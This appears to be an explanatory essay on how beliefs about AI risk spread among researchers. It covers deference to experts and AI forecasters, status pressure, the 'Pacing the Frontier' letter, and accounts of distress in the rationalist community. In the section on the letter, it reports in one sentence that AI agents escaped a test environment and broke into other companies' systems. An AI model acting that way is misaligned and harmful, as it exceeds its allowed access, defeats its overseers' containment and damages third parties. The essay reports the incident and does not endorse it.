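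Research topics can also spread by deference. *Mechanistic interpretability*, the attempt to work out which computations inside a model produce its behaviour, became very popular. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, has called this popularity misguided and attributed it to the views of Anthropic's leaders and related grantmakers. Academics in a neighbouring field complained that newcomers kept rediscovering existing methods. It is rational for a student who needs a grant to work on a topic funders favour, even while privately doubting it, so a topic's popularity doesn't prove that the people working on it believe in it.

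A second article, Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies*, extends the criticism to politics. It argues that a technical community raised the alarm about extinction before building a coalition with broad appeal.

A writer on the Effective Altruism Forum thinks that people in AI safety hold similar views largely because the field attracts those who already find the danger vivid. In this account, some of them become senior, choose the research agenda and award grants to people who share their outlook, and newcomers then start to adopt it too. Selecting like-minded people and copying colleagues' views would look the same in a survey, but only copying would involve people changing their views after they joined.

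The AI safety community is less uniform than its critics suggest. For *Big Picture AI Safety*, McLean (2024) interviewed 17 AI safety experts and asked them not to defer to others. They disagreed more than McLean had expected. Seven accepted, to some degree, the standard story in which a misaligned AI takes over, and two explicitly rejected it. Seven thought the first human-level AI would be similar to then-current language models, while four expected something quite different. When McLean asked about the community's mistakes, common answers included insularity and too little independent thought.

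If experts disagree more in interviews than in public, outsiders may be mistaking the views of a few prominent people for a consensus. But McLean chose the interviewees partly because their opinions differed, and nobody from MIRI was available, so the sample isn't evidence of how much disagreement is typical.

### Who deserved to be believed?

Technologists have good reasons to defer. To check even one timeline forecast, Ilse, the imaginary researcher who tests language models, might have to assess chip production, electricity supply, the history of algorithms and the economics of data centres. She would do most of this badly, and if she spent a year on it, she would have no time to test models.

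*Superforecasters* are people with exceptional records at predicting events such as elections and wars. According to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*, a 2015 study found that they could predict events 300 days ahead about as reliably as ordinary forecasters could at 60 days. So it seems reasonable to expect them to do well on AI too.

In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) compared forecasts with 18 months of results. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most. AI experts also underestimated it, but by less. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic, but someone who assumed their six-month predictions would take six to 18 months would have been fairly accurate.

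| Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|
| Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have $90 billion in combined annualised revenue by the end of 2026 | They reached $100 billion by July |
| Most forecasters expected AI to manage three-hour tasks with 80% reliability by the end of 2026 | It did so by April |
| *AI 2027*, a scenario of very rapid progress, had the largest AI company earning $38 billion a year in September 2026 | Anthropic was earning about $65 billion |
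| The median AI researcher, surveyed in December 2024, expected AI to solve a famous open problem in mathematics around 2054 | OpenAI's AI agents solved one in September 2026, with a computer-checked proof |

Todd, who co-founded 80,000 Hours, was more bullish than most but still too cautious about mathematics. He forecast that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard problems, by the end of 2026, but it reached 94% by September. He also put the chance of AI solving a famous open problem by December 2027 at only 7%.

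Company leaders had the most to gain from hype, yet their forecasts were more accurate than those of independent forecasters with excellent records. This is evidence against judging forecasts by the forecaster's motives. The leaders had also seen unreleased models, which may matter more than their motives.

Nobody can yet say which of the people named in the 2022 survey gave the right date for transformative AI. But Kokotajlo, whom respondents named less often than Cotra, went on to lead the team that wrote *AI 2027*. Todd reports that events have moved at 70–90% of the scenario's pace. That makes it one of the most accurate forecasts, so in this case the most popular source wasn't the best one.

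Eighteen months of results are a weaker test than they seem. Most of the questions depended on whether progress would stay fast, so a forecaster who got that right would look good on nearly all of them. Someone who always predicts rapid progress would have done well in this period but badly in a slow one. Todd also scored his own forecasts along with everyone else's.

The ranking also differs by question. Most forecasters, including Todd, correctly expected no large effect on employment or economic output by now. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* points to a question on which superforecasters expected faster progress than experts did. Their median forecast was that AI would beat their own record on a forecasting test by 2028, compared with 2030 for experts and 2033 for the public. Good Judgment has a stake in the superforecasters' reputation, but anyone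 can check the recorded forecasts.

The results give technologists good reason to trust AI experts over generalists about how quickly AI will improve in the next year or two, but a much weaker reason to adopt an expert's p(doom). Nobody has a track record of predicting human extinction, and someone who correctly predicted a test score may have no special insight into whether governments will cooperate or alignment will work.

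### Deferring to AI

Technologists can now ask an AI, rather than a person, for a forecast. Hindustan Times reported that in September 2026 an AI won the Metaculus Cup, a forecasting tournament with hundreds of entrants, for the first time, and that other AIs came second and fifth. Alexander (2026) writes in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that AI forecasters now equal or beat the best humans on traditional questions, such as who will win an election. Good Judgment objects in *Not So Fast* that the human scores on one prominent test date from 2024, so humans have had no chance to improve on the scores the AIs are compared with.

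Even if the AIs are as good as they look, Alexander lists conditional forecasts, which estimate how one event would change the chance of another, among the remaining challenges. The questions that matter most to a worried researcher are of this kind, such as "How much would my work lower the risk of catastrophe?" The AIs could also cause new cascades. They draw on much of the same news and commentary as human forecasters, and if a thousand engineers each consult the same model, they get something closer to one opinion than to a thousand independent ones.

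People may give AI predictions more authority than is justified. *Faith in AI can narrow the futures individuals consider* (Naito and Shirado, 2026) tested this with a version of Newcomb's paradox. Participants could take Box B alone or both Box A and Box B. Box A always contained $1. Box B contained $3 if an AI had predicted that the person would take only Box B, and nothing if it had predicted that they would take both. Participants didn't see the prediction, and they knew their choice could no longer change what was in Box B.

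| | AI predicted "only Box B" | AI predicted "both boxes" |
|---|---|---|
| Take only Box B | $3 | $0 |
| Take both boxes | $4 | $1 |

Taking both boxes pays a dollar more whether Box B is full or empty. But someone who trusts the prediction may reason that people who take only Box B tend to find it full, and so give up the certain dollar. The researchers had no forecasting system and fixed the "predictions" in advance.

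They ran four studies with 1,305 people recruited through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research:

- **Study 1** (200 people). When an AI supposedly made the prediction, 41% took only Box B. When a random wheel decided what was in the box, 26% did.
- **Study 2** (601 people). The figures were 42% for people who first chatted with the AI and 45% for those who didn't, compared with 15.3% when a random generator decided.
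- **Study 3** (303 people). In imaginary situations, such as whether to attend another job interview, people gave up the extra option in 26.7% of cases with an AI prediction, 36.6% with a human expert's prediction and 10.6% with none.
- **Study 4** (201 people). People played five rounds and saw the result each time. In one group the AI always predicted "both boxes", so Box B was always empty. In the last round, 30.6% still took only Box B.

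Across the first two studies, an AI prediction multiplied the odds of giving up the dollar by 3.39. Naito and Shirado put the loss at between 10.7% and 42.9% of earnings, depending on what the AI predicted. But this estimate compares participants with people who always take both boxes. Some participants would have given up the dollar even with a random wheel, so the AI caused only part of the loss.

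Some philosophers defend taking only Box B when the predictor is reliable enough, so Naito and Shirado don't call the choice irrational in itself. But with these prizes, that reasoning favours Box B alone only if the AI is right more than two-thirds of the time. On average, participants in Study 2 thought it would be right about 62% of the time. At that accuracy, even someone who treats their choice as evidence of the prediction should expect about $1.86 from Box B alone and $2.14 from both. Some participants rated the AI's accuracy higher than that, but people who took only Box B didn't clearly rate it higher than the others did.

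The experiments offer little evidence about technologists. The participants were members of the public, and none of them had to decide whether to believe an AI's opinion. They were reacting to the idea that it had predicted their own behaviour. An engineer who asks a model when AGI will arrive and repeats the answer is doing something different. Still, one relevant result is that people who scored higher on an AI literacy questionnaire were more likely to leave the dollar behind, so knowing more about AI didn't seem to make them less likely to defer to it. But the questionnaire covered being aware of AI, using it and evaluating it, which many people can do well without having built a model. Human experts also had a larger effect than the AI in Study 3, so the habit of deferring to a confident predictor probably has little to do with whether the predictor is a machine.

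## How does concern for status shape what researchers say about AI risk?

Researchers can keep quiet about worries that would embarrass them, or play up ones that would impress people, so what they say about AI risk may differ from what they believe. Both pressures seem to exist. In parts of Silicon Valley people mock anyone who sounds worried, while some AI safety researchers have overestimated how gloomy their colleagues were. It is much less clear how much either pressure changes what people say.

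### From fringe topic to "doomer"

Worry about AI catastrophe used to seem odd in computer science departments. Naomi Saphra, a Harvard researcher who studies how language models work, told Transformer that people regarded it with the suspicion they feel towards someone trying to recruit them to a religion.

Much of that changed after ChatGPT's launch in November 2022. Geoffrey Hinton, who later won a Nobel prize for his work on neural networks, quit Google in 2023 to talk more freely about the dangers. The company heads signed the extinction statement a few weeks later, along with Bill Gates and the musician Grimes. According to *The AI Doomers Are Getting Doomier*, it became almost common in Silicon Valley to ask people for their p(doom). Some commentators were scornful, and spiked's *The problem with AI apocalypticism* (2023) complained of "doom-mongering". Students were keener, and applications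 to MATS, the research fellowship, rose about twentyfold in three years. Saphra now calls AI safety a "super, super hot topic".

A *doomer* is someone who thinks an AI catastrophe is likely or wants to slow AI down, and the word is usually an insult. Jasmine Sun, a journalist who reports on the AI industry's culture from San Francisco, has described it as the lowest-status label in Silicon Valley. She told 80,000 Hours in June 2026 that this is most true among venture capitalists and startup founders, who tend to believe that technological progress is always good. To them, a doomer is a timid pessimist who would have blocked the Industrial Revolution. The word is less of an insult inside the leading AI companies, because many people there fit the description.

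Sun also describes a fashion for what she calls *vice signalling*, in which founders try to look daring by sounding reckless. The startup Mechanize advertised a plan to replace all human labour, and another, Cluely, used the slogan "Cheat on everything". She thinks this atmosphere steers impressionable young people away from cautious work on AI. Technical safety researchers have some protection, since Hinton and other famous scientists share their concerns. Sun worries more about journalists and policy researchers, whose colleagues may mock them for taking extinction seriously and who have no AI company salary to make up for it.

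Part of Sun's evidence comes from hour-long, off-the-record conversations with researchers at the leading companies, some of whom are her friends. Researchers who know they won't be quoted can admit things their employers would dislike, so these conversations are good evidence that an attitude exists but poor evidence of how common it is. Sun gives no count, readers can't question the people she spoke to, and a journalist's acquaintances aren't a random sample.

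Her claim about careers is especially hard to check because it concerns people who never entered the field. MATS's popularity shows that plenty of young people still want to do technical safety work, but more might have applied without the mockery. A university could test this by showing half of its computer science students posts that ridicule doomers, offering everyone the same safety fellowship, and comparing how many in each half apply.

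### Misjudging what colleagues think

Mockery can silence people even when most of them privately disagree with it. Suppose Marek maintains training software at an AI company, and a colleague tells a joke about doomers over lunch. Marek is worried about AI but laughs because he doesn't want to seem gloomy. Five of the seven other people at the table are also worried and laugh for the same reason, and each concludes from the laughter that nobody else is worried. Psychologists use the term *pluralistic ignorance* for cases where most members of a group privately hold a view but wrongly think that most others don't.

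In the best-known study, the psychologists Deborah Prentice and Dale Miller asked Princeton undergraduates in 1993 how comfortable they were with students' drinking habits, and how comfortable they thought the average student was. Students tended to rate themselves as less comfortable than average. The Daily Princetonian's *Sex and alcohol on campus* (2005) points out that an overwhelming majority can't be less comfortable than average. The students had probably hidden their own unease while believing that everyone else was as comfortable as they seemed. Over a term, men's attitudes moved towards the norm they had imagined, but women's did not.

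In Schroeder and Prentice's *Exposing Pluralistic Ignorance to Reduce Alcohol Use Among College Students* (1998), some new students discussed how students misjudge one another's comfort with drinking, while others discussed how to make decisions about alcohol. Four to six months later, the first group reported drinking less than the second.

An information cascade can look like pluralistic ignorance from outside, but people in a cascade come to believe the opinion they copy. Marek hasn't changed his mind about AI and is only wrong about what his colleagues think. An anonymous poll would therefore expose the pluralistic ignorance at his lunch table, but it might have no effect on a cascade, because people would repeat the copied opinion in the poll.

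In spring 2024 AE Studio, a technology company that also does alignment research, ran a survey that could detect such mistakes. About 125 alignment researchers rated their agreement with a series of statements, then predicted what the alignment community as a whole believed (Berg, Rosenblatt and Pop, 2024, *Key takeaways from our alignment research survey*).

| Subject | Respondents' own views | Their prediction of the community's views |
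|---|---|---|
| AGI within five years | Most did not expect it | Most would expect it |
| Making AI more capable while also working on alignment | Compatible | Incompatible |
| Significant progress on alignment before AGI | Fairly hopeful | Not very hopeful |
| Making alignment research more multidisciplinary | More than 55% in favour | Lukewarm |

Respondents also overestimated, by a factor of about 2.5, how much their colleagues valued high intelligence, and underestimated how much their colleagues valued hard work and getting on with people. But they predicted very accurately which research directions the community found promising, so they weren't bad judges of their colleagues in general.

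The first three rows show that these respondents thought their colleagues expected AGI sooner, and had less hope for alignment, than they actually did. This doesn't fit the idea that researchers hide their fear from one another. If status affected what they said, it may have encouraged them to sound more alarmed than they felt, the reverse of the pressure Sun describes among startup founders. More than 60% supported pausing or dramatically slowing AI development, but Berg and colleagues don't report how much support respondents predicted, so the survey can't show whether they underestimated it.

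The sample could also explain the gaps, because AE Studio recruited almost everyone through posts on LessWrong. If these volunteers were more relaxed than the rest of the field, their predictions about the field could have been right. The answers are also out of date, because AI has improved greatly since early 2024 and many of the same people may now expect AGI much sooner.

### "Pacing the Frontier"

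On 28 July 2026, staff from rival AI companies published *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a short statement that soon had 1,171 signatures. It warned that the companies might be close to automating AI research, and that AI could then improve too fast for anyone to understand or control. No company or country wants to slow down alone, and the world "lacks the technical and governance tools to deliberately pace frontier-wide progress". The signers asked the US government to support an international effort to develop those tools.

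The AI workers described in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) did not ask anyone to slow down yet. In the article, Peter Wildeford, head of policy at the AI Policy Network, who had spoken to many of them, said they didn't want a pause but wanted the option of slowing down later.

The signers of *Pacing the Frontier* included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI, Jakub Pachocki and Shengjia Zhao. Evan Hubinger also signed, as did Jacob Coxon, several weeks before he quit Anthropic. A copy of the list made by akrolsmir (2026) on launch day has 1,134 names, including 533 from Anthropic, 330 from OpenAI, 191 from Google and 62 from Meta. Another count that evening, quoted in thezvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, used staff numbers from LinkedIn and estimated that about 9.8% of Anthropic's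 employees had signed, compared with 3.3% of OpenAI's and 1.9% of Google DeepMind's. The list is good evidence of what many senior people were willing to say, but the great majority of staff did not sign, and they may have disagreed, been too nervous, or not got round to it.

John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, said he signed because the statement "helps establish common knowledge about the possible need for coordination mechanisms". *Common knowledge* is stronger than widespread agreement because it requires everyone to know something, know that everyone else knows it, and so on.

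Two companies might each be willing to slow down if they were sure the other would too. But if each believes the other wants to race, both will race. A consultant could privately tell each chief executive that the other is worried, but neither would know whether the other had received and believed the same message. A public letter signed by both removes that doubt. Jeff Klingner, an engineer at Google, gave a similar reason for signing one. He thought coordination would become possible once people at different companies, in China as well as the US, could see that the others also wanted to slow down.

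This works only if both companies would rather slow down together than win. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) presents the situation less hopefully, as one in which each company gains by racing whatever the other does. Learning that a rival is worried wouldn't stop either of them. They would need a way to check that everyone had slowed down and to penalise cheating. The signers may have wanted the government's help for that reason.

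### Did the letter reveal agreement or create it?

The letter may have exposed a view that people at AI companies already shared. In a 2025 LessWrong discussion, *Safety researchers should take public stance*, several company employees called the race to build superintelligence reckless. One who worked on making Anthropic's models more capable thought that even a worldwide halt lasting decades would be better than continuing as things were. This employee often said so inside the company with few social consequences, but didn't expect this to be true elsewhere. Another participant had felt a vague fear of speaking publicly while at OpenAI, and realised only later that there was often nothing specific to fear.

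Some people stayed quiet for tactical reasons rather than out of fear or embarrassment. A safety researcher at Google DeepMind argued in the same discussion that public criticism would annoy senior colleagues and make it harder to persuade them to build AI more safely. The researcher also doubted that even 50 employees would publicly ask for everyone, including their own company, to stop. The 1,171 signatures don't refute this, because the letter asked for much less.

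In testimony published by openparliament.ca, the computer scientist David Duvenaud told a Canadian parliamentary committee that people at AI companies discuss their opinions openly on Twitter and that theirs is "not a secret insider opinion". But a silent colleague can't tell from a few outspoken people on social media how many others agree with them.

There is also good reason to think people changed their minds shortly before the letter. In April Anthropic announced that an unreleased model could find and exploit security flaws that had gone unnoticed for almost two decades. In June the company called for a way to pause AI development worldwide. On 21 July, a week before the letter, OpenAI revealed that its AI agents had escaped a test environment and broken into at least two other companies' systems. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, told reporters he had talked to White House officials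 about the need to slow development. Geoff Penington, who signed from OpenAI, wrote that he used to wish big improvements in training were easier to find and now half wished they were harder.

The wording made agreement easier too. The organisers wrote "pace" instead of "pause", and didn't mention extinction. As a result, people with very different expectations could sign:

- Drake Thomas of Anthropic put the chance of an outcome about as bad as human extinction at roughly 40%, as thezvi's *The Pacing of the Frontier* reports.
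- Dean Ball of OpenAI thought that things would probably go extraordinarily well with even moderate prudence. The slowdown he had in mind was temporary and would still leave progress faster than it was in 2026.
- Jeremy Hadfield of Anthropic didn't think the current pace was dangerous yet.
- Danny Sawyer of Google warned that a badly planned attempt to control the pace could do more harm than good.

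Nate Soares, the president of MIRI, complained that the letter was too soft. He objected to its opening line about a "dramatically better future", since experts disagree about whether AI's chance of destroying civilisation is 2–20% or above 90%. If engineers disagreed like that about a bridge, he wrote, someone would close it immediately. A blunter letter would have shown more clearly how frightened people were, but Ball and Hadfield might not have signed it.

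Deference could also have led some people to sign the statement. Anthropic and OpenAI both endorsed it, and Altman said that OpenAI had helped shape its language, so employees of either company who signed were agreeing with their employer. Some people may have signed because Amodei or Pachocki had. This motive is less likely for the 267 people on the launch-day list who signed anonymously, since nobody they wanted to please would have known.

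Most plausibly, many staff were already uneasy, the break-in made more of them uneasy, and the letter's request was mild enough for both groups to support. Confirming this would have required asking employees in, say, March, June and August whether they wanted the option of slowing down and what share of their colleagues they thought agreed. If the letter corrected pluralistic ignorance, their estimates of colleagues' support would have jumped in August while their own support hardly changed. If events persuaded people, their own support would have risen too.

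The letter may have made it easier for researchers to make stronger statements. By September, Pachocki hoped voluntary slowdowns would become "commonplace" (quoted in Sloan, 2026, *Pacing consensus*). But he also thought no company had solved alignment well enough to keep growing its models at full speed for much longer, so he may have been responding to the technology rather than to his colleagues' signatures.

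### Does raising the alarm pay?

Some critics think that status and money encourage people to exaggerate the danger. Andrew Ng, who co-founded the Google Brain research team, made this case in *The Psychology of AI Doom*, a Halloween letter in The Batch. He argued that companies that train large models can use fear to win rules that burden their competitors, including developers who give their models away. Founders can use it to impress investors, since a technology powerful enough to destroy the world would seem valuable. Alarm is also an easy way to get attention, and it lets a company present its own product as the safe one.

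Concern for status can shape what researchers say about AI risk without anyone lying. Ng has seen people give a mild warning, receive praise for it, and become more alarmist over time. Once they have taken a public position, they feel obliged to stay consistent with it. But he admits that any particular person's motives are hard to guess, and he prefers to argue about the merits of policies. He also declares that he strongly supports open-source AI, whose developers could be hurt by the rules he opposes.

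Concern for status does not easily explain people who lost money or jobs by speaking out. Daniel Kokotajlo, the forecaster who later led *AI 2027*, quit OpenAI in 2024 and refused to sign a promise not to criticise it. He expected to lose shares worth most of his family's wealth, although OpenAI later let him keep them. Several other safety researchers left the company that spring, and a group of whistleblowers then complained publicly about OpenAI, as Platformer's *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* describes. Not all of those who left suffered for it. Jan Leike, who had led one of OpenAI's safety teams, soon found a job at Anthropic.

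Attention is a more plausible reward than money in some of these cases, since Hinton became a regular guest on television and Coxon's post reached millions. Attention can't have motivated the anonymous signers, and it doesn't explain why a former OpenAI employee criticised the company's publication rules to Transformer but withheld his name for fear of retaliation. Taking such risks suggests that people believe what they say, though people have also made great sacrifices for false beliefs.

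Ng's argument is more convincing about companies, but it needs refining even there. The same former employee described policy, communications and legal staff searching papers for anything unflattering, and some researchers avoided projects that they didn't expect to pass this review. According to another account from inside OpenAI, researchers needed much less evidence to make claims about AI's benefits than about its downsides. A company that simply profited from fear would have had little reason to do this. But a company might profit from a sweeping warning about the power of future AI, which makes its technology look impressive, while suppressing a paper about a specific fault in a product it already sells.

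The science writer Philip Ball goes further than Ng. In *We're all going to die, but not from AI* (October 2026), he argues that the AI industry imposed the story of doom on everyone else. He thinks technology companies have promoted a myth of brilliant men whose inventions ordinary people can't understand, and now seem to believe it themselves. He was dismayed that so few journalists questioned what Coxon and Hubinger said, and thinks the rest assumed that the people who build AI must know best.

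Worry about AI risk is older than today's AI companies, so they didn't invent it, but they can amplify it. The linguist Emily Bender thinks they do this to distract from environmental damage and the exploitation of workers, according to Tech Policy Lab's *AI companies distracting with fear-mongering, Faculty Associate says* (2026). Hoes and Gilardi found no such distraction in their headline experiments with members of the public, but they didn't test journalists or politicians.

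Ball's point about expertise also applies to "Pacing the Frontier". Its signers know more than almost anyone about how quickly AI research is speeding up, but most have no special knowledge of whether the United States and China could verify a slowdown. The 1,171 signatures from AI companies are therefore much weaker evidence about verification than about the speed of research.

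## Can a close-knit community make fear of AI worse?

A close-knit community can probably make some people's fear of AI worse, but nobody has measured how often this happens. Most of the direct evidence comes from essays by current and former members of the rationalist community, a social network that formed around LessWrong and Eliezer Yudkowsky's writings on how to think clearly. It overlaps heavily with the AI safety community, and many members live around Berkeley, California, where colleagues may also be friends and housemates.

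Several of the essays are about Yudkowsky's institute MIRI and the Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR), which taught reasoning techniques at workshops. Some attendees later went into alignment work.

### "Here's the exit"

Michael Smith, who writes as Valentine, co-founded CFAR in 2012 and left in 2018. He later concluded that he had been using fear of the end of the world like an addictive drug. In November 2022 he published "Here's the exit" on LessWrong, for readers who were afraid of AI and wanted to stop being afraid.

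Valentine described someone with an unbearable feeling that has nothing to do with AI, who finds that thinking hard about catastrophe drowns it out, much as alcohol might. When the pain returns, the person mistakes it for fear of AI and thinks harder. Valentine accepted that the arguments about AI might be sound. He thought this made the habit hard to notice, because people who try to examine their fear end up discussing the arguments instead.

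Other people then strengthen the habit, because one person's alarm sets off another's. Being caught up in the fate of the world can also be thrilling. When Valentine was most absorbed in it, even how CFAR dealt with rubbish at its workshops seemed to him to affect humanity's chances. At other times he collapsed in despair.

He said readers could tell they were misjudging their situation if their bodies were reacting to an emergency but their survival didn't depend on what they did in the next few minutes. He advised them to pause when thoughts about AI came up, notice their breathing, and face the underlying fear a little at a time. He claimed they couldn't do much about the real problem until they had done this.

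Some readers recognised themselves. One had spent years ruminating about AI strategy as an escape, and would have been afraid to stop because their place among their friends seemed to depend on it. Becoming more secure in other parts of life had helped them more than introspection. Another had watched friends compete over who was most worried, because being more alarmed implied being more intelligent.

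Others who thought AI would probably wipe out humanity said their experience was nothing like this. They objected that Valentine had found a problem in himself and assumed everyone else had it. He had also warned that people's thoughts would hide the real fear from them, so he could treat any denial as a symptom. One critic pointed out that the same argument could be used to tell a baseball fan that loving the Red Sox was an addiction to suffering.

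Another reader challenged the bodily test by imagining someone locked in a room who will die of thirst in a few days. The door has a five-digit code, and trying all 100,000 combinations at one per second would take nearly 28 hours. The prisoner has every reason to hurry, though no particular minute matters much. Someone replied that the danger is real but a pounding heart doesn't help anyone work through the combinations. The reply is a good argument for a much smaller claim, that panic is a poor way to handle slow problems. People can accept that claim whatever they think caused the panic.

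### The 2028 checkpoint

Valentine made a more cautious case in *Consider chilling out in 2028* (2025). He suggested that some people carry distress from infancy, before they had words for it. Describing a terrible future lets them express it, and friends who agree seem to be responding to the distress. But agreement doesn't comfort them, so they describe the danger in still darker terms. Valentine wasn't sure that this was happening and admitted that the idea would be hard to disprove. He said that people who felt confident in their view of AI could reasonably ignore him.

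He proposed checking in January 2028. If the situation then felt basically as it had in mid-2025, with more urgent warnings but no disaster, he said the community should seriously reconsider its focus on doom. He argued that frightening people makes sense when a house is burning, but not when it is sinking into quicksand over decades, because nobody can stay on high alert for that long.

Readers thought he had picked the wrong year. One said most people with fairly short timelines expected AGI around 2032 to 2037, so a calm 2028 would be consistent with about 80% of recorded forecasts. Another thought sprinting now and relaxing in 2028 was backwards if the danger was growing. AI has since improved so quickly that few people would now say things feel as they did in mid-2025.

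A bigger weakness is that the checkpoint would test forecasts of AI but reveal little about why people are afraid. Frightened people might have made an honest mistake if AI had stalled, and some of them may be using AI to express an older pain even if it keeps improving quickly.

Seeing how people's fear changes when their forecasts change would be more revealing. People who are afraid because of a forecast should feel better when the expected date moves later, while those who were already afraid should soon find another reason for their fear. One commenter, who had expected AGI as early as *AI 2027* described, wrote that pushing their forecast back by about a year had been really nice psychologically. This person's fear, at least, seems to have eased when the forecast changed.

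### How the idea itself can unsettle people

In Valentine's account, people are in pain first, and the pain later becomes focused on AI. Anna Salamon, who led CFAR, described in her essay *Reality-Revealing and Reality-Masking Puzzles* (2020) how the prospect of transformative AI could disrupt people's lives whether or not they were already in pain. She drew on 12 years of conversations with a few hundred people who were beginning to take that prospect seriously.

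She compared the experience to losing a childhood religion. New atheists may wonder for a while whether they should bother getting out of bed or caring about their friends. Both are still worth doing, but their old reasons involved God, and finding new ones takes work. Similarly, someone who decides that AI may soon end or transform the world might agonise over buying a hot cocoa, because the money could do something important. Another person might go to the beach because rest is on their to-do list, and be unable to understand why their friends are chatting about things that won't affect everyone's fate. Hobbies, a day job and even honesty can seem trivial compared with those stakes.

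People's judgement can suffer as well. Salamon's examples include someone who reasons that AI risk is extremely important, and therefore assumes that a random person at MIRI knows more about the worrier's career than the worrier does. Such deference is hard to defend, because someone who knows a lot about alignment may know nothing about the person asking.

Salamon thought that CFAR had sometimes made this worse by weakening what she called people's epistemic immune system, the habits that protect them from nonsense and rash decisions. These habits include saying "I don't know" when they lack good evidence, avoiding ideas that repel them, pursuing several goals at once, and doing some things just because it's their job. Such habits can stop someone from thinking about AI risk at all, because it sounds outlandish. But a person who learns to override them to consider a strange idea that may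 be true is then less protected against false ones. Salamon guessed that the damage was significant but not overwhelming.

Salamon's account is more credible because she was criticising her own organisation. It also fits people who had no earlier trouble, which Valentine's does not. But she spoke mainly to people in the middle of this change, and those who read about AI and carried on as before had less reason to talk to her. Some of the distress may also be hidden. Many people told her that AI risk was only abstract to them, then burst into tears or showed other strong emotions when she asked certain questions.

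### The dispute over MIRI and CFAR

Jessica Taylor, a researcher at MIRI from 2015 to 2017, wrote the best-known account of harm. In *My experience at and around MIRI and CFAR* (2021), she described having a psychotic break in October 2017, spending one to two weeks in a psychiatric hospital, and then being severely depressed for months. She had taken psychedelic drugs to try to fix several mental problems at once. She thought her surroundings had contributed too.

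As people around Taylor came to expect AGI sooner, MIRI became more secretive and told researchers not to ask one another about their work. People discouraged her from publishing a blog post about when AI would arrive. Someone told her that doubting the short timelines amounted to claiming she reasoned better than Yudkowsky. She came to feel that solving alignment was uniquely her job. Most of her social life was within the community, and she grew distant from family and old friends.

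She wrote that she had heard for more than a year that even a blog post could help destroy the world, so it was hardly surprising that she came to believe her own thoughts could too.

Taylor also counted at least three other psychiatric hospitalisations in the immediate social circle, though not all of those hospitalised had worked for MIRI or CFAR. She didn't think the two organisations were uniquely harmful. She thought ordinary companies often damage their employees' mental health too, and she didn't regret choosing MIRI over Google.

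Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist and blogger, replied that Taylor had left out the most important cause, a circle of people around one critic of MIRI and CFAR. He said it encouraged drug use and a deep distrust of society, discouraged treatment, and recruited from the two organisations' social network, which was why the crises seemed to cluster there. Many readers sided with him. By December, Taylor's post had fallen from above 200 points to 61, while Alexander's comment had 382.

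Alexander then spoke to the man he had blamed, who disagreed, and Alexander updated his comment. The two agreed that one part of the community had gone through a group of related crises around 2017, but that the man might not have been central to it. Alexander still suspected that the man had unintentionally contributed through his ideas. In the comments on *My experience at and around MIRI and CFAR*, someone who thought Alexander was probably counting their own crisis wrote that the man had nothing to do with causing it.

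Taylor replied in *Occupational Infohazards* (2021) that she had been taking psychedelics before she talked with the man at any length. When she became ill, friends looked after her at home for a week and then sent her to hospital while they were in touch with him, so in her case the circle had not prevented treatment. She put more weight on MIRI's secrecy and on her job, which involved thinking seriously about whether a future AI might torture enormous numbers of people.

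She had to make corrections too. One passage of her reply had misread what Alexander meant by a psychiatric emergency. In her original post, she wrote that she had asked a CFAR instructor whether the idea was to improve yourself psychologically until you became Elon Musk, and that the instructor said "yes". Salamon later clarified that this was only some people's plan, and that the community usually accepted people who didn't want to change.

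Details also changed as people repeated the story. *The speed of rumor* (2022) describes a conversation in which someone had to correct a damaging claim about drug doses and was alarmed at how easily such errors spread.

The participants broadly agree that the crises happened, and a senior figure at MIRI accepted that Taylor was truthfully reporting what she remembered. They disagree about the causes, and personal accounts can't settle that. Taylor was dealing with drugs, lost sleep, secrecy, frightening ideas and conflict with colleagues in the same period, so even she can't know what would have happened without one of them. No one knows how many people belonged to the social circle, so it's also impossible to say whether the number of crises was unusually high. In *Adele Lopez's Shortform*, a LessWrong discussion, someone who recruited people to work on AI risk recalled spending more than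 200 hours on psychosis in the wider community, before mostly stopping around 2018.

### Isolation, sacrifice and repeated talk

The writer Ozy Brennan belongs to the rationalist community. Brennan's essay *Why Are There So Many Rationalist Cults?* (Asterisk, 2025), based partly on interviews, describes perhaps half a dozen small groups on the community's edge with very strange beliefs. Some seem to have harmed nobody, while others did serious damage. The harmful groups tended to have little contact with outsiders, to believe they had a special part in saving the world, and to spend long hours analysing one another's psychology.

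Brennan chose these groups because they were strange or harmful, so the essay can't show how often isolation leads to harm. An ordinary research office is also very different from a tiny sect. But milder versions of the same conditions are common in AI safety.

Suppose that Ilse, the imaginary researcher who tests language models, shares a house with four colleagues and rarely sees anyone else. When an alarming new model comes out, she hears about it at work, at dinner and at a party, and nobody she meets that week thinks the alarm is excessive. If she decided that the alarm was excessive, or that she wanted a different career, she might risk her friendships and her home as well as her salary. Living with colleagues can also protect her, since they may notice that she isn't sleeping and make her take a week off.

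Competition over who sacrifices most could add to the strain. If Ilse's housemates work through their holidays because the world is at stake, she may feel that taking hers would show she doesn't care. If she cancels it, the next person will find it harder to take theirs. Salamon's worried cocoa buyer has a similar doubt about a much smaller pleasure. Such pressure might partly explain why guilt was so common among the people Greenberg surveyed, though he didn't ask what their colleagues gave up.

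In 2002 the psychologist Amanda Rose introduced the term *co-rumination* for friends' habit of going over the same problems again and again, speculating about them and dwelling on bad feelings. *Prospective Associations of Co-Rumination With Friendship and Emotional Adjustment* (Rose, Carlson and Waller, 2007) followed 813 schoolchildren for six months. Girls who co-ruminated more became closer to their friends, but also more anxious and depressed. Boys who co-ruminated more became closer to their friends without the extra distress. Girls who were more distressed at the start also went on to co-ruminate more.

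The finding suggests why a frightened group might keep having conversations that make its members feel worse, though schoolchildren's conversations about their troubles may be a poor guide to how adults react to talk of extinction. If Ilse stops joining the nightly discussion of doom, she may sleep better but feel less close to her housemates. Valentine's reader, who feared losing friends by giving up rumination, faced the same trade-off.

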